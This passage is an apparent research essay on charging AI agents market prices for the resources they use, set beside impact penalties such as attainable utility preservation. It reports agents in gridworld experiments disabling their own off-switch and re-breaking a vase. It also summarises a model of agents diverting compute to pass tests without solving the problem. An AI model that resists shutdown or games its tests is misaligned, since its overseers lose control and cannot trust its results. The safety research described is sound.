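# Market prices as a measure of what an agent's resource use costs other people

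## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A resource charge is a penalty on an AI agent for using things that other people could have used instead, such as electricity, computing time, land or labour. The designer multiplies the quantity of each thing the agent uses by its market price, adds up the results, and subtracts a suitably weighted total from the score the agent tries to maximise. The idea combines the textbook economic principle that a competitive price roughly equals what others give up by going without a thing with AI safety research on agents that leave the world mostly as they found it.

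A weather laboratory might tell an agent to fit a statistical model to last year's records. The agent can get an adequate fit in 10 machine-hours (one machine running for one hour is a machine-hour), or it can try thousands of variants over 10,000 machine-hours and get a very slightly better one. If its reward depends only on the fit, the agent uses the 10,000. Other people needed those hours, so a hospital analyses its scans a day late and a graduate student drops an experiment. The laboratory will get a bill, but the agent has no reason to economise if the bill doesn't affect its reward.

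### Penalising side effects without a list

The laboratory could write the hospital and the student into the reward by hand, but it would then have to think of everyone else as well. Research on side effects starts from this difficulty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase in its path while moving a box across a room. A designer who foresees this can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment leaves the agent indifferent to the rest, so it will cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) adds that the list of prohibitions has to grow with the agent's power. A rule against killing people soon needs further rules against imprisoning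 them and taking away their happiness or liberty.

The alternative is a low-impact agent, which Arbital's *Low impact* defines as a hypothetical agent that avoids disastrous side effects by trying to avoid large side effects of any kind. If told to paint all cars pink, it would not release self-replicating paint machines that keep going after the last car. The hope is that "few side effects" has a simpler core than "no bad side effects", since "bad" depends on the whole of human values. *Low impact* concedes that nobody yet knows how to state that core compactly.

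Most attempts to penalize side effects have the same form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans write in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) as the specified reward minus λ times d. Here d is the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline, usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The weight λ sets how much reward the agent must gain to justify a given distance. Attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner proposed in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), defines d as the change in how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals.

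Choosing d is the hard part. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an example of a physical measure going wrong. Suppose an agent works out that its actions have moved the Earth very slightly, and that over a billion years this will shift the orbits of the planets. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human being is trivial by comparison. So the measure needs weights that reflect what people care about. Market prices are roughly weights of this kind, and people already produce them by trading.

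### Five terms from economics

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use that is lost when somebody uses a resource. The economist David Henderson gives the example of a person who goes to the cinema instead of reading at home, whose opportunity cost includes the pleasure of the book. In another of his examples, a student's year costs $32,000 because the student pays $4,000 in tuition, the state adds $8,000, and the student gives up $20,000 in wages. The wages are most of that sum, but they appear on no bill. Similarly, nobody sends an invoice when an agent runs on servers that its owner bought years ago, but those hours have an opportunity cost if somebody else could have rented them.

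Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give for something. If the graduate student would pay $3 for a machine-hour and not a cent more, the student's willingness to pay is $3. (A richer student with the same experiment might pay $30, so the figure does not measure need alone.)

Marginal value is what one more unit is worth to a person who already has some. The student needs the first hundred hours to finish the experiment but would use the next hour only to repeat a check. Econ4Everyone's *Supply and Demand Key Terms* lists this drop in value as diminishing marginal benefit, which means that the more of a good people consume, the less they will pay for another unit.

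A competitive market has many buyers and many sellers of identical goods, each trading a small part of the total. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand* gives the example of a market for a second-hand textbook, where 24 copies sell for $8 each. A seller who asks for $9 sells nothing, because another seller asks for $8.

A price-taker is a buyer or seller too small to change the price. A student in that market can buy as many copies as they like at $8 but cannot bargain anyone down to $7. An agent that rents 10 machine-hours is surely a price-taker too, but one that rents a large share of a region's machines is not.

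### The charge as a formula

With these terms in hand, the proposal fits on one line:

objective = task reward − λ(p·z)

The task reward is whatever the designer already gives the agent for doing the job. The list of quantities the agent uses is z, and the list of their prices is p. The resource charge, p·z, is the sum of each quantity times its price. If the agent uses 10 machine-hours at $2 each and hires a technician for one hour at $40, p·z is $20 + $40 = $60. The weight λ converts dollars into units of reward.

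Suppose that the short run in the laboratory scores 90 points for fit and the long run 91, and neither involves a technician. The long run costs $19,980 more, so it comes out ahead only if λ is below about 0.00005 points per dollar. With λ at 0.001, the short run ends at 89.98 points and the long run at 71. If the laboratory can state the task reward in dollars, 1 is a natural value for λ. The agent then uses another hour only when that hour is worth at least its price to the laboratory. A larger λ adds a margin of caution by requiring the hour to be worth more than its price.

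The charge aims to measure the opportunity cost that the agent's use of inputs imposes on other people. The agent does not need to know that the hospital exists. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) similarly argued that when tin becomes scarcer, its users need to know only that some of the tin they used to consume now earns more elsewhere, and that most of them need not know where or why.

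This penalty needs very little information compared with other impact penalties. Its baseline is an agent that uses nothing, for which p·z is zero, so it requires a meter and a price list but no forecast of how the world would have gone otherwise. Broader measures can fail because every action disturbs the weather a little and small disturbances grow. A penalty on all changes can therefore reach its maximum whatever the agent does, and Arbital notes that it then no longer affects the agent's choice. The price-based penalty avoids this problem because it counts only the resources used, so ten machine-hours cost $20 however the weather changes afterward.

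Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme would compare the world with and without the AI on millions or billions of variables, from the air pressure in Dhaka to closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The resource charge is simpler, but it ignores nearly all of these variables. It does count the AI's own electricity consumption, which Armstrong and Levinstein exclude because it depends too directly on whether the AI is on.

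### Who has argued for which part

Nobody seems to have published the whole proposal. Its parts have different authors, who wanted different things from them.

Among work on AI safety, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) comes closest to the proposal. Drexler argues that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous when its goals are open-ended and its resources weakly limited, but can make it safer when its task is bounded. Abilities that a task does not need take resources to build and run, so if the objective penalises resource use, stronger optimisation removes them. An efficient translation system will not plan a vehicle's route, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Planning also takes computation, so a system trained to use few resources has less room to devise a perverse plan with surprising side effects. The argument requires an objective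 that is bounded in space, time and scope, and that penalises both resource use and unintended effects that matter to people.

This argument relies on an engineering analogy without experimental support, and its translation example is out of date. People now translate with general-purpose language models that also write code and plan journeys, because one broad system turned out to be cheaper to build than many narrow ones. Pressure to cut costs therefore does not always make a system narrower. The argument's simpler claim, that an agent has a reason to use less when it pays for what it uses, still holds.

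Drexler's weights on computing cost also differ from the prices in the resource charge. Drexler writes that they "need not reflect external economic costs", because designers can pick them to shape the system. That is right if the aim is a small, narrow system, and a designer might then price computation at fifty times the market rate. But if the charge is meant to measure other people's losses, designers can't choose p so freely. They should add any extra severity through λ, which raises all the prices together and leaves their ratios unchanged.

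The economic half is older, dating to 1988, when Drexler and Mark Miller proposed running large software systems as markets. Under the scheme in *Markets and Computation*, storage space and processor time have owners who charge for their use, and each software object is accountable for the cost of its own activity. Miller and Drexler describe the cost of consuming a resource as an opportunity cost, and argue that working prices can lead simple programs to decisions that serve the general interest. In their companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, they note that the price of processor time will vary between processors and from moment to moment. For the weather laboratory, this means that a thousand hours on idle machines at night may take less from other people than a hundred at the busiest time of day. Miller and Drexler wanted to make computing efficient, however, and were not trying to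 limit what a powerful agent does to the world.

A term very like λ(p·z) appears in work on learning agents that share limited resources. *Pricing Mechanism for Resource Sustainability in Competitive Online Learning Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) charges each agent for the resources its action uses, with a weight β on the price. Prices rise with congestion, and a thought experiment in the paper shows why a higher β is not always better. If β is high, all the agents may move to whichever resource is cheapest, overload it, drive up its price, and then all move to the next. One agent in a large market would not cause this, but many copies of the same agent using the same price list might.

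Two works from 2026 bear on whether scarcity can restrain an agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that any agent with goals needs resources, above all computing power, so whoever controls those resources has leverage over the agent's choices. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models an economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents that can divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Diverted capacity earns the firm nothing, which restrains the agent because the model assumes it cares partly about profit. Market prices add to this restraint. When agents divert more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, so each remaining unit of useful computing becomes more profitable and diverting it gives up more profit. But diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, which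 weakens the restraint because it would reduce profits without affecting the agent's score on the unauthorised task.

Pinter's result depends on the agent already giving weight to its owner's income. A resource charge adds the cost directly to the objective, which helps with the agent in the laboratory, whose reward did not include money. It does not help with an agent that pursues something other than the objective its designers wrote.

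### Having the hours and using them

When an agent takes 10,000 machine-hours, other people can lose by going without those hours, as with the late scans and the dropped experiment. They may also suffer from what the agent does with the hours, and the price does not measure that harm. An hour costs $2 whether the agent uses it to work on weather records or to break into a hospital's network. Pinter's example of agents imposing costs on other firms is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The market price of the computing time behind such an attack covers the hours that others went without but not the damage to the victim, which economists call an externality.

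Researchers on impact penalties have mostly worried about the second kind of harm. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, and remark that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The LessWrong user Vaniver, in a 2019 answer to the question *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, similarly separated costs from side effects because minimising side effects also minimises the good ones. A resource charge covers only costs, so it does not penalise an agent for helping bystanders or for hurting them.

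Charging the robot for electricity can even give it slightly more reason to go straight through the vase, because steering around it takes a few more seconds and a little more electricity. A designer could count the vase as a resource the robot uses up and enter it in z at $30, but would then also need entries for the socket, the wall and everything else the robot might break.

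## Why a competitive price equals what others give up

The owners of large computers in some region have 60 hours a day to rent, and for now nobody can add more. In order from the most valuable use downward, the x-th hour is worth 100 − x dollars to its user, so the tenth is worth $90, the fiftieth $50 and the eightieth $20. (These machines are much bigger than the ones that rent for $2.)

At $30 an hour, users want 70 hours of machine time but only 60 are available, so users who would otherwise miss out offer more. At $50, users want only 50 hours, so owners with idle machines cut their prices. The market settles at $40, where users want exactly 60 hours, and the price equals the value of the least valuable hour in use.

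The weather laboratory's agent rents one hour and leaves 59 for everyone else. The other users give up the hour they value least. If they can divide that hour into minutes, the value of those minutes falls from a rate of $41 an hour to $40 an hour, so they lose $40.50. A $40 charge is 50 cents less than their loss. For a tenth of an hour, the loss is $4.005 and the charge is $4. The gap in dollars is half the square of the hours rented, so a price-taker, which rents very little, can ignore it.

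The loss is this small only because users can trade. The 60 hours are worth $70 each on average, so without trade, an agent that seized hours at random would cost other people an average of $70 per hour. In a market, a hospital that loses its machine can rent another for about $40, and the user who ends up without one had little to gain from the hour at that price.

The $40.50 is the value of the lost use, before any payment. The laboratory pays the owner about the same amount, which roughly compensates other people as a group. The remaining users may pay up to a dollar more per hour, but the owners receive that increase, so the users' loss and the owners' gain are equal in money.

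### When producers can supply more

Over a longer period, owners can run more machines. If the x-th hour costs them 10 + x/2 dollars to produce, the price is still $40, because the sixtieth hour costs $40 to produce and is worth $40 to its user.

When the agent rents an hour in this market, the price rises to about $40.33. In response, other users give up a third of an hour, which they valued at $13.39, and owners produce two-thirds of an hour more, at a cost of $26.78. The total is $40.17, which is closer to the price than the $40.50 of the fixed market.

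The production cost is also a loss to other people, because the electricity and labour needed for the extra machine-hour had other uses. Makowski and Ostroy (1992), in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, describe a perfectly competitive firm's costs in this way. In their account, the firm's wage bill measures what its workers could have produced elsewhere. The argument about machine-hours also applies to the electricity and to the fuel used to generate it.

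The split between displaced users and extra production depends on how readily users and producers respond to the price, which is hard to find out. The agent's designer does not need to know the split. At the margin, a displaced hour and a newly produced hour are both worth $40, so any mix of the two is also worth $40 per hour.

### The same result for a whole bundle

An agent usually uses several resources, and the people it affects can adjust their spending when they lose something. The general argument therefore starts from the indirect utility function, v(p, m), which is the highest wellbeing a person can reach at prices p with income m. The marginal utility of money, μ, is how much v rises when m rises by a dollar.

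A person who spends an income as well as possible gets the same wellbeing from the last dollar spent on each good. If a dollar of machine time added more than a dollar of food, the person would buy more machine time and less food. So one more unit of a good with price pᵢ adds μ times pᵢ. If the person loses a small bundle z, the losses add up to μ times p·z:

v(p, m − p·z) ≈ v(p, m) − μ(p·z)

Dividing the fall in wellbeing by μ turns it into money and leaves p·z, the resource charge.

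A numerical example shows how close the approximation is. Suppose a student's wellbeing is the natural logarithm of machine-hours plus the natural logarithm of meals. The student has $1,000, an hour costs $2 and a meal costs $10. The student does best by spending half the money on each, which buys 250 hours and 50 meals and makes μ equal to 0.002. If the student then loses 10 hours, worth $20, the formula gives a fall in wellbeing of 0.0400. The actual fall is 0.0408 if the student does without the hours, and 0.0404 if the student skips a meal to buy back some of them. Dividing by μ converts these losses to $20.41 and $20.20.

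Rearranging the budget saves the student only about 20 cents. By the envelope theorem, small adjustments near the best choice make almost no difference, so a small loss can be valued without predicting how people will adapt to it. This doesn't work for large losses. If the student lost all 250 hours and couldn't buy any back, their utility would fall to minus infinity, because it depends on the logarithm of hours, but p·z would be only $500.

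Everyone in a competitive market faces the same prices, so the total loss in money is p·z no matter who gives up which part of the bundle. But the total loss in wellbeing depends on who gives up what, because μ is larger for poorer people.

### Conditions, and what happens without them

The usual conditions come from the First Welfare Theorem. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, states that if markets cover everything relevant, everyone takes prices as given, and no effect on other people falls outside the price system, then a competitive market is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Drèze and Stern (1990), in *Policy Reform, Shadow Prices, and Market Prices*, list what can interfere in practice, including taxes, externalities, quotas, controlled prices, tariffs, markets with few sellers, and poor information. Most of these push the price away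 from the loss to others in a predictable direction, and the market with expanding supply shows by how much.

A tax raises the price above what others give up. If the government charges a $15 tax on each hour, users pay $50, owners keep $35, and the market shrinks to 50 hours. One-third of the agent's hour still comes from other users, who valued it at $50, and two-thirds from new production, which costs $35. Other people therefore give up about $40, while the agent pays $50. A subsidy has the opposite effect. This calculation covers only one market, and Drèze and Stern warn that a correct average must also include shifts in demand in all other markets.

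A seller with market power also sets the price too high. A single owner of all the machines would earn the most by renting out 36 hours at $64 each, although the last hour costs only $28 to produce. If the agent then used one more hour, about 60% of it would come from other users and 40% from new production, so other people would give up about $50 for an hour priced at $64.

The price is too low when production causes harm that nobody pays for. If the power station supplying the machines does $6 of damage to its neighbours' health for every machine-hour produced, the agent's hour adds $4 of damage, because only two-thirds of it is new production. That brings the true loss to about $44.

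A designer could instruct an agent to treat prices as fixed, but Makowski and Ostroy distinguish following this rule from being too small to affect the price. In their example, a worker supplies a large share of the labour in a market. The wage equals what the last unit of labour produces, so the worker's total pay is less than what their labour adds in total. Similarly, an agent told to treat a price of $40 as fixed could still make a very large purchase that displaces hours worth far more than $40.

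Prices can also stay up when demand falls. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported in late 2026 that a sudden surplus of AI chips had left servers without buyers. An agent that rents an idle server takes nothing from another user, so the real cost is mostly electricity and wear. A rental rate above that cost is too high. Drèze and Stern reach a similar result for goods in excess supply, but they add that it also matters who receives the seller's profit.

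Perrier adds the condition that whoever chooses must also be the person whose welfare counts. The theorem assumes this, and earlier economists had no reason to state it, but it fails when an AI delegate's objective differs somewhat from its owner's. In the market for machine-hours, the student's software assistant might bid $40 for an hour that the student would value at $5. If the laboratory's agent outbids it, the price puts the student's loss at $40 when it is actually $5. The more of the bidding that software does, the more the accuracy of the charge depends on how well each bidder represents its owner.

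### Software licences and capped prices

A software licence is a clear example of a price that overstates what other people give up. If the agent needs a $500 statistics package, the developer can issue another copy for almost nothing, and nobody else goes without. The $500 is a transfer from the laboratory to the developer.

Charging the agent $500 for the licence can even increase the loss to others. If the agent could write a substitute in 100 machine-hours at $2 each, the substitute would be cheaper, at $200. But writing it takes machine-hours that other people wanted, and copying the package takes none. The same mistake is possible with datasets, journal articles and anything else people can copy.

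The developer's mark-up is justified because somebody had to pay for writing the package. Makowski and Ostroy give the example of Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera. A sole producer who follows the price-taking rule can earn no profit, even if people would lose a great deal without the product. So the laboratory should still pay the $500, but the agent's charge does not have to match that bill. The designer can enter the licence in p at the cost of one more copy, which is about zero, and the laboratory then decides separately whether it can afford the package.

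Some licences are scarce. If the laboratory owns ten seats and the agent occupies one all week, a colleague may have to wait, even though the laboratory's bill stays the same. The cost recorded for the agent's use should then be what the colleague loses by waiting.

Capped prices create the opposite error. If a regulator holds the price at $20 in the earlier market with exactly 60 hours, users want 80 hours. If the 60 hours still go to the most valuable uses, the agent's hour displaces one worth about $40, twice the price. If a lottery allocates them, the agent's hour displaces an average one of the 80 that users want, which is worth $60, three times the price. For a rationed good, Drèze and Stern therefore start with how much the person who would have received the next unit was willing to pay, then adjust for what that person would have had to pay.

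A university cluster that is free for staff and always full is an extreme case of underpricing. Its listed price is zero, so the agent has no reason to use less of it. For a penalty meant to limit an agent's impact, a price that is too low is usually a worse error than one that is too high, which at least makes the agent use the resource sparingly.

### Shadow prices

A steelworks can look profitable at distorted prices and still make a country poorer. Economists who advise governments have long corrected for this by replacing the market price of each good with its shadow price, the loss to society from having one unit less of it.

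Drèze and Stern define the shadow price through an optimisation. Let V* be the highest social welfare that a government can reach with the supplies and policy tools it has, where social welfare combines people's wellbeing using weights that somebody has to choose. The shadow price νᵢ of good i is the rate at which V* rises with its supply:

νᵢ = ∂V*/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is a quantity supplied, so an agent that uses a unit lowers V* by νᵢ. With this definition, a small public project raises welfare exactly when it makes a profit at shadow prices, and no other relative prices have that property. Only the ratios matter, because doubling every shadow price changes no decision. The ratios are also enough for the resource charge, which becomes λ(ν·z), because λ absorbs any common factor.

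Finding ν is the hard part. Drèze and Stern show why with an economy of one person, who works on a state farm and eats corn. If the government can assign labour and corn directly, the shadow price of corn in terms of labour equals the rate at which the worker would willingly exchange them. If the government has to hire labour at a wage and cannot levy a flat tax, the shadow price equals a different rate, the one at which the farm turns labour into corn. A good's shadow price therefore depends on what people and governments would do after losing a unit of the good, so estimating it requires a model of the economy.

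There are some shortcuts. If a country trades a good freely and cannot affect its world price, using one more unit means importing one more, and the relevant price is the world price. A computer chip might cost $400 abroad and $500 at home because of a tariff. The country gives up $400 of foreign currency for it, and the other $100 goes to its own treasury. (A full calculation also values foreign currency, which may be scarcer than the exchange rate suggests.)

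Labour has a shadow price too. A technician the agent hires at $40 an hour might otherwise work on a family farm, because jobs at that wage are scarce. If an hour's work there adds $15 of crops, the lost output is $15. Drèze and Stern then subtract the social value of the household's extra income, so the shadow wage can be below $15.

They conclude that shadow prices match producers' prices only under restrictive conditions, and they would not usually expect a match, so a list of market prices may not show what other people lose. An agent's designer could respond by estimating every shadow price, but that would take the effort that charging market prices was meant to avoid. It seems better to keep market prices for most things and correct those with the largest known errors, such as the free cluster and the $500 licence. Shadow prices are valid only for small changes, so even a perfect list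 of them would not fit an agent that uses a large part of a market.

### Prices that a computer works out

Electricity grid operators routinely compute shadow prices. One such price, the locational marginal price, is the cost of delivering one more megawatt-hour to a particular point on the grid. It differs between points because power lines have limited capacity. ISO New England, which operates the grid in six American states, calculates these prices at more than 1,000 points and updates them every five minutes in its real-time market.

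Penn State's *Locational Marginal Pricing* gives an example of a grid with two towns. The smaller town uses 100 megawatt-hours and has a generator that produces at $20 per megawatt-hour. The larger uses 800 and has a generator that produces at $40. If the line between them could carry any amount, the cheaper generator would supply both towns and the price would be $20 in each. But the line carries only 500, so the more expensive generator has to supply the last 300 in the larger town. One more megawatt-hour there costs $40, while in the smaller town it still costs $20. An agent charged at these prices would have a reason to run its job on servers in the smaller town, even if it knew nothing about the line.

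The operator finds all these prices at once by working out the cheapest way to meet demand everywhere without overloading a line. Hedman (2025) explains in *Summer Tutorial* that the price at each point is the shadow price of the requirement that supply equal demand there. It need not match any generator's cost. In one of Hedman's three-point examples, the generators cost $50, $70 and $100 per unit, but the price at one point is $90. To deliver one more unit there without overloading a line, the operator has to raise the $70 generator by two units and cut the $50 generator by one, which adds $140 and saves $50.

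A price can also be negative. In another example, one more unit of demand at a certain point relieves a full line. The operator can then produce three more units at $50 each from one generator and two fewer at $100 each from another, which saves $50. An agent that uses electricity there reduces everyone else's costs, so a resource charge at that price would rightly be a payment to the agent.

Hedman also shows that a shadow price can have more than one value. When a line is exactly full, one more unit of demand may cost $60 while one unit less saves only $50, and any price between the two solves the operator's problem. In one case, the software Hedman uses reports $90 when one more unit would cost $100. An agent adds to demand, so its charge should use the higher figure.

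The electricity price still depends on what generators ask for, so it can include mark-ups, and it leaves out any smoke damage that generators do not pay for. A laboratory on a fixed tariff would also have to give its agent the local price separately, because that price would not appear on the laboratory's bill.

*Pricing the Internet* (MacKie-Mason and Varian, 1993) proposed a similar system for data. At the time, organisations paid a flat fee for their connection and nothing for each packet, the small unit in which the internet carries data. When the network was full, one person's packet could delay or crowd out another's, and the sender paid nothing for this. The network chose between packets at random or in order of arrival, so a video link for a heart operation had no priority over a computer game.

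Under their "smart market", every packet would carry a bid, the most its sender would pay to get it through. The network would admit as many packets as fit, starting with the highest bids, and charge each sender the highest bid it turned away. If there is room for three packets and the bids are 9, 7, 5, 4 and 1 cents, the first three get through and their senders pay 4 cents each. If any one of those three had not been sent, the 4-cent packet would have taken its place, so each sender pays exactly the value of the traffic their packet displaces. If there is room for every packet, the price is zero.

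A sender with one packet has no reason to bid anything but its true value. A higher bid makes a difference only when the price turns out to exceed what the packet is worth, and a lower bid only risks losing a place that was worth having. (A sender with many packets can sometimes push the price down by bidding low on a few of them.)

When an extra packet only slows the others down, MacKie-Mason and Varian derive the price p = (n/K)D′(Y), where n is the number of users, K is the network's capacity, Y is the share of it in use, and D is the cost of delay to each user. One more packet raises Y by 1/K and each user's delay cost by D′(Y)/K, so the price equals the added delay cost across all n users. With 1,000 users, a capacity of 10,000 packets and a D′ of 2 cents, the price is 0.2 cents per packet. Without the charge, users keep sending until another packet is worth nothing to them.

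Unlike locational electricity pricing, this scheme remained little more than a proposal. Its inventors called it preliminary and tentative, and *Pricing network services*, a later work that builds on it, still describes it as a preliminary proposal. Measurement was one obstacle, because the main American research network already carried over a billion packets a day. MacKie-Mason and Varian therefore suggested recording perhaps one in a thousand and charging only at busy times. They also worked out that, if the cost of adding capacity is constant, the network should use the money to expand whenever its congestion charges bring in more than the cost of its capacity. The added capacity then lowers the price of a packet.

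## What attainable utility preservation measures, and how a price differs

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing what it could still achieve. An agent that burns its last fuel can no longer drive anywhere, and one that takes over a power station can do much more than before. AUP counts both changes as impact. A resource charge instead measures what other people who wanted the fuel can no longer do.

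### The penalty and a small example

The designer gives the agent a main task and a list of auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. For each auxiliary goal, Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent would collect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. *Towards a New Impact Measure* compares utility to the dollars a person has, and attainable utility to the additional dollars the person could get within a year by acting optimally.

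The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, add up how far an action moves each of these figures:

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

objective = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

The scale is usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total the agent could achieve across the list if it did nothing for now. Dividing by it keeps the penalty the same if the designer doubles every auxiliary reward. The weight λ roughly reflects how wrong the designer suspects the task reward might be.

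A small example from *Towards a New Impact Measure* shows how the calculation works. An agent stands in a room with a bucket of paint and a closet whose door opens only one way. The agent's task is to paint the square beside it, which earns 1 point. The four auxiliary goals are a painted square, a clean square, being in the closet and being outside it. Each is worth 1 if the agent can achieve it and 0 if it can't. At the start, the agent can achieve any of the four.

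If the agent paints the square by knocking over the bucket, it can never have a clean square again, but the other three goals remain possible. One of the four figures changes by 1, so the average change is 1/4. If the agent walks into the closet instead, it can neither paint the square nor get out, and the average change is 1/2. This early version of AUP divides the average change by an allowance, here 0.5, and subtracts the result from the agent's reward. Painting scores 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, entering the closet scores 0 − 0.5/0.5 = −1, and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent paints the square and then stops. With an allowance of 0.2, painting would score −0.25 and the agent would do nothing.

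### Opportunity cost, power and one paperclip

Turner argued in 2018 that any departure from inaction has at least one of two effects. It may have an opportunity cost, because resources used for one goal are no longer available for others, or it may increase the agent's power, making many different goals easier to reach. Making one paperclip has very little of either effect. Turning the planet into paperclips uses up nearly everything, and inventing a powerful general-purpose planning method helps with almost any goal.

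According to the theorem behind this argument, which Turner calls "no free attainable utility", an agent cannot change its ability to achieve its own goal without also changing its ability to achieve some other goal. Suppose an action improves the agent's ability to achieve its goal because it makes certain observations more likely, and the goal gives those observations a high score. Some other goal also gives them a high score, so the agent's ability to achieve that goal improves too. The same reasoning applies when an action reduces the agent's ability to achieve its goal.

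This result is weaker than it may sound. It covers every goal a computer could evaluate, including absurd ones, such as a goal that gives the highest score to any history in which the agent took exactly this action. It requires the agent's prospects to change for only one of these goals, by any amount. So it doesn't show that a harmful action will change the agent's prospects by much, or that a designer's list of thirty goals will include one of those affected. Turner has a separate reason to expect a short list to work: power serves as a "common utility achievement currency", since an agent with more resources can do better at almost anything. On this view it hardly matters what the auxiliary goals are, and a single goal, such as remaining switched on, might be enough.

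A designer still has to decide how much change to allow, and it is hard to tell whether a given difference between two Q-values is large or small. Turner proposes building a device that makes one paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy, whenever the agent sends it a signal. The agent calculates the penalty for sending that signal, and that penalty becomes the unit of impact. The designer then allows the agent N units, starting with a small N and raising it until the agent is useful.

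An agent could allow itself more impact by inflating the unit, so any action it expects to inflate the unit carries a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the agent can ever gain from the task. The device might also have a surprisingly large effect, so Turner suggests measuring 50 similar actions, using the smallest non-zero result, and never letting the unit rise above its lowest value so far.

The paperclip serves as a unit of measurement, much as money does. The derivation of the resource charge converted a loss of wellbeing into dollars by dividing it by μ, the marginal utility of money. Similarly, dividing a change in the agent's prospects by the change that one paperclip causes expresses it in paperclips. Both divisions also correct for wealth. Using a paperclip's worth of energy reduces a rich agent's prospects less than a poor one's, so the unit shrinks as the agent grows richer and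 the allowance doesn't grow sharply.

The agent's own abilities determine how many paperclips everything else is worth. If an agent runs entirely on servers and none of its auxiliary goals involve farmland, a field is worth no paperclips to it, although farmers might pay $10,000 for the field. The dollar price reflects what the field is worth to those farmers. However, Turner's unit doesn't need a market, so it can cover things that nobody sells.

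### Experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are small grids of squares that an agent moves through one step at a time. The agent had 20 steps, and in four of the five worlds it earned a point for reaching a goal square. The experimenters deducted two points from their own score if the agent caused a particular side effect, but the agent could not learn from this deduction because it was not part of the agent's reward. AUP used 30 auxiliary goals with randomly generated rewards, and λ was 0.67.

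Each world tested for a different mistake. In the first three, the agent could push a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it, bump into a person, or disable its own off-switch. In the fourth, it earned its point by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the mistake was to then put the vase back on the belt. In the fifth, a pallet was moving toward a person, and the mistake was to interfere with it.

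An ordinary learning agent pushed the crate into the corner and walked into the person. An AUP agent that could simulate the next nine steps avoided all five mistakes. Changing one design choice at a time showed which choices this depended on:

- When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent stopped the pallet, because the pallet's movement counted as a change.
- When it compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued the vase, collected the point and put the vase back to break. In that other world the vase was broken, so an intact vase kept adding to the penalty.
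- When it counted only falls in the agent's abilities, the agent disabled the off-switch, because staying on lowered none of them.

AUP avoids the problem with the pallet and the vase by comparing each action with doing nothing in the agent's current state.

A version of the agent without the simulator still disabled its off-switch. For example, an auxiliary goal might pay one point for every step the agent stays on, with each later point worth 0.996 times the one before. The goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step, because it can still disable the switch afterwards. The penalty is the difference, which is 1. If the comparison had followed the waiting agent until its shutdown, the penalty would have been 250.

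The results were also sensitive to λ. Reaching the goal square ended the run and reduced the attainable value of every auxiliary goal to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the agent's net reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. As few as five random goals prevented the side effect, which supports the idea that an agent's prospects for different goals rise and fall together. But these worlds had only a few dozen states and one possible side effect each, so it is unclear whether the same would hold in more complicated ones.

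Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) studied that question in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, using SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent can disrupt a pattern just by walking up to it, and the damage can spread. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Its reward did not depend on the green patterns, and the experimenters counted damage to those as side effects.

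The experiment used one auxiliary goal because learning thirty random goals would have taken far too long in such a large world. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number, which served as the goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how high it could push that number, and another 3.9 million training on its task with the AUP penalty. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning method without a penalty.

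| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, no random new cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A cruder penalty counted how many cells differed from the start. In the three tasks without random new cells, an agent with this penalty caused as few side effects as the AUP agent, or fewer, but earned less reward. In the fourth task, where much of the world changed by itself, it usually earned no reward.

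These are good results for a single goal that nobody chose for its content. However, the main comparison tested agents on the same eight levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, though AUP still caused fewer than the agent without a penalty. Using more auxiliary goals did not improve results as it had in the gridworlds, which surprised Turner and colleagues. The agent stopped moving when the final λ was well above 0.5.

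Turner brought both studies together in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Some later work keeps the form of the penalty but changes what it measures. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace attainable utilities with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models. This avoids calculating the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, which is hardly practical for an agent that writes software. They also adjust λ while the agent works.

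### A price adds up other people's attainable utility

The indirect utility function, the source of the resource charge's formula, is an attainable utility. The situation is a person's income and the prices, the actions are the person's purchases, and the goal is wellbeing.

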